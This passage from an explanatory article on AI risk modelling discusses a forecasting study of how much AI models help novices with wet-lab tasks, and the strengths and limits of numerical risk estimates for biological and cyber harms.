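Even here, rare, large awards account for most of the expected cost. The $31,591 figure is an average on a logarithmic scale, which is close to a typical award, but an expected cost requires the ordinary average. Awards in the data range from hundreds of dollars to millions. If they follow a lognormal distribution, as such data often do, the ordinary average is roughly 13 times the typical award, and using it raises the expected cost by the same factor. This estimate can draw on a record of 202 court awards, but no such record exists for an engineered pandemic.

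### A test of the experts

All these methods rely on experts to fill the gaps, and it is seldom possible to check their answers. Active Site's laboratory trial provided a chance to do so. While it was still running, its organisers approached the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports what 77 people expected. They were 30 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions on many subjects, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The main question was what share of novices would complete all three core tasks.

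| Median forecast | Internet only | Internet and models | Second figure divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. Nearly everyone overestimated how well novices with models would do, the superforecasters by 11 percentage points and the virologists by 35. Perhaps people who do this work every day forget how hard it is for a beginner. But the groups were small, and the differences between them were not statistically significant.

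The ranking is different in the last column. The virologists were the least accurate about how many novices would succeed, but their forecasts implied the smallest relative benefit from the models, which was closest to the result. Risk models often need this ratio more than the success rate. The trial's estimate of the ratio was also so uncertain that the data are compatible with even a true doubling. The trial showed clearly that the forecasters had overestimated the novices, but it gave much weaker evidence that they had overestimated the models' effect.

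Parry and colleagues also asked for the probability that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate was 0.3%. Three months later, after learning the trial's results, 65 of the 77 respondents answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%.

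That change is small compared with the forecasters' initial disagreement. In the first survey, a quarter of them put the risk at 0.005% or less and a quarter at 1% or more, a 200-fold difference. The 15 people who had predicted the trial best gave a median of 0.18% before and 0.10% after, so better predictors of the trial gave only slightly lower estimates of the risk. The estimates moved closer together in the second survey, but by then respondents had also seen each other's forecasts, and people can converge on a wrong answer.

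The forecasters also estimated the outbreak risk supposing a future trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with models and 5% without. Their median estimate rose to 0.7%, a little over twice the original figure. If novices were the only source of risk, one would expect this fivefold uplift to raise the risk about fivefold. The smaller increase would make sense if novices accounted for about a third of the original risk, and accidents and trained people for the rest.

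Most of them didn't expect such a result soon. They predicted that if the trial were repeated, 7% of novices with models would succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030. These forecasts may be too low, since 2026 models give better advice than the ones in the original trial did.

Murray and colleagues want to register predictions for cybersecurity trials in the same way, which would be the best available check on their fifth step. In their ransomware study, superforecasters led the discussion, but only cybersecurity experts gave estimates. On this evidence, superforecasters' estimates would be worth collecting too.

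### What the numbers are good for

The main argument for numerical estimates is that other people can find the mistakes in them. When a developer writes that an AI model "does not significantly increase" risk, the claim is so vague that almost nothing could show it to be wrong. If a risk model predicts ten times the usual damage and losses stay flat, the risk model needs revising. One of Murray and colleagues' risk models predicts a substantial rise in ransomware attacks per gang once AI can solve all of BountyBench, and they expect the rise to be large enough for security firms to notice. Numbers also help experts find where they disagree. Two experts with different totals may find that they differ only on the number of gangs.

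Other industries set numerical limits on risk. American aviation rules, for example, limit failures that would prevent a safe landing to fewer than one per billion flight hours. Murray and colleagues hope regulators will eventually set similar limits for AI.

The objection is that the figures look most precise where knowledge is weakest. In the four-step example, suppose careful trials had measured the first three steps almost exactly, but the chance of the last could be anywhere from 0.005 to 0.5. The overall chance would then be anywhere from 0.06% to 6%, and better data on the first three steps would hardly narrow that range. The hardest step often has the least data, because few people have attempted it and researchers can't safely test it. Murray and colleagues also say that their method probably understates extreme losses, since experts give a range around the average rather than the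 worst case.

Yu and colleagues cite a stronger objection from Dobbe, a researcher on system safety, who argues that probabilistic methods may not suit AI at all because its failures come from interactions between people and systems, not from parts that break at random. Yu and colleagues reply that this is true of every complex technology, and that nuclear and aviation engineers treat their estimates as incomplete aids to decisions. This is a fair defence of the method, but those engineers have decades of recorded failures to check their estimates against.

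Risk models are more reliable for comparing risks than for estimating total risk. A safeguard that halves the number of attempts halves the expected harm, whether the last step succeeds one time in two or one time in 200. A developer can therefore use a risk model to choose between safeguards, or to decide which step to study next, without knowing how often the hardest step succeeds. The developer would need that number to show that an AI model keeps the yearly risk below a fixed limit.
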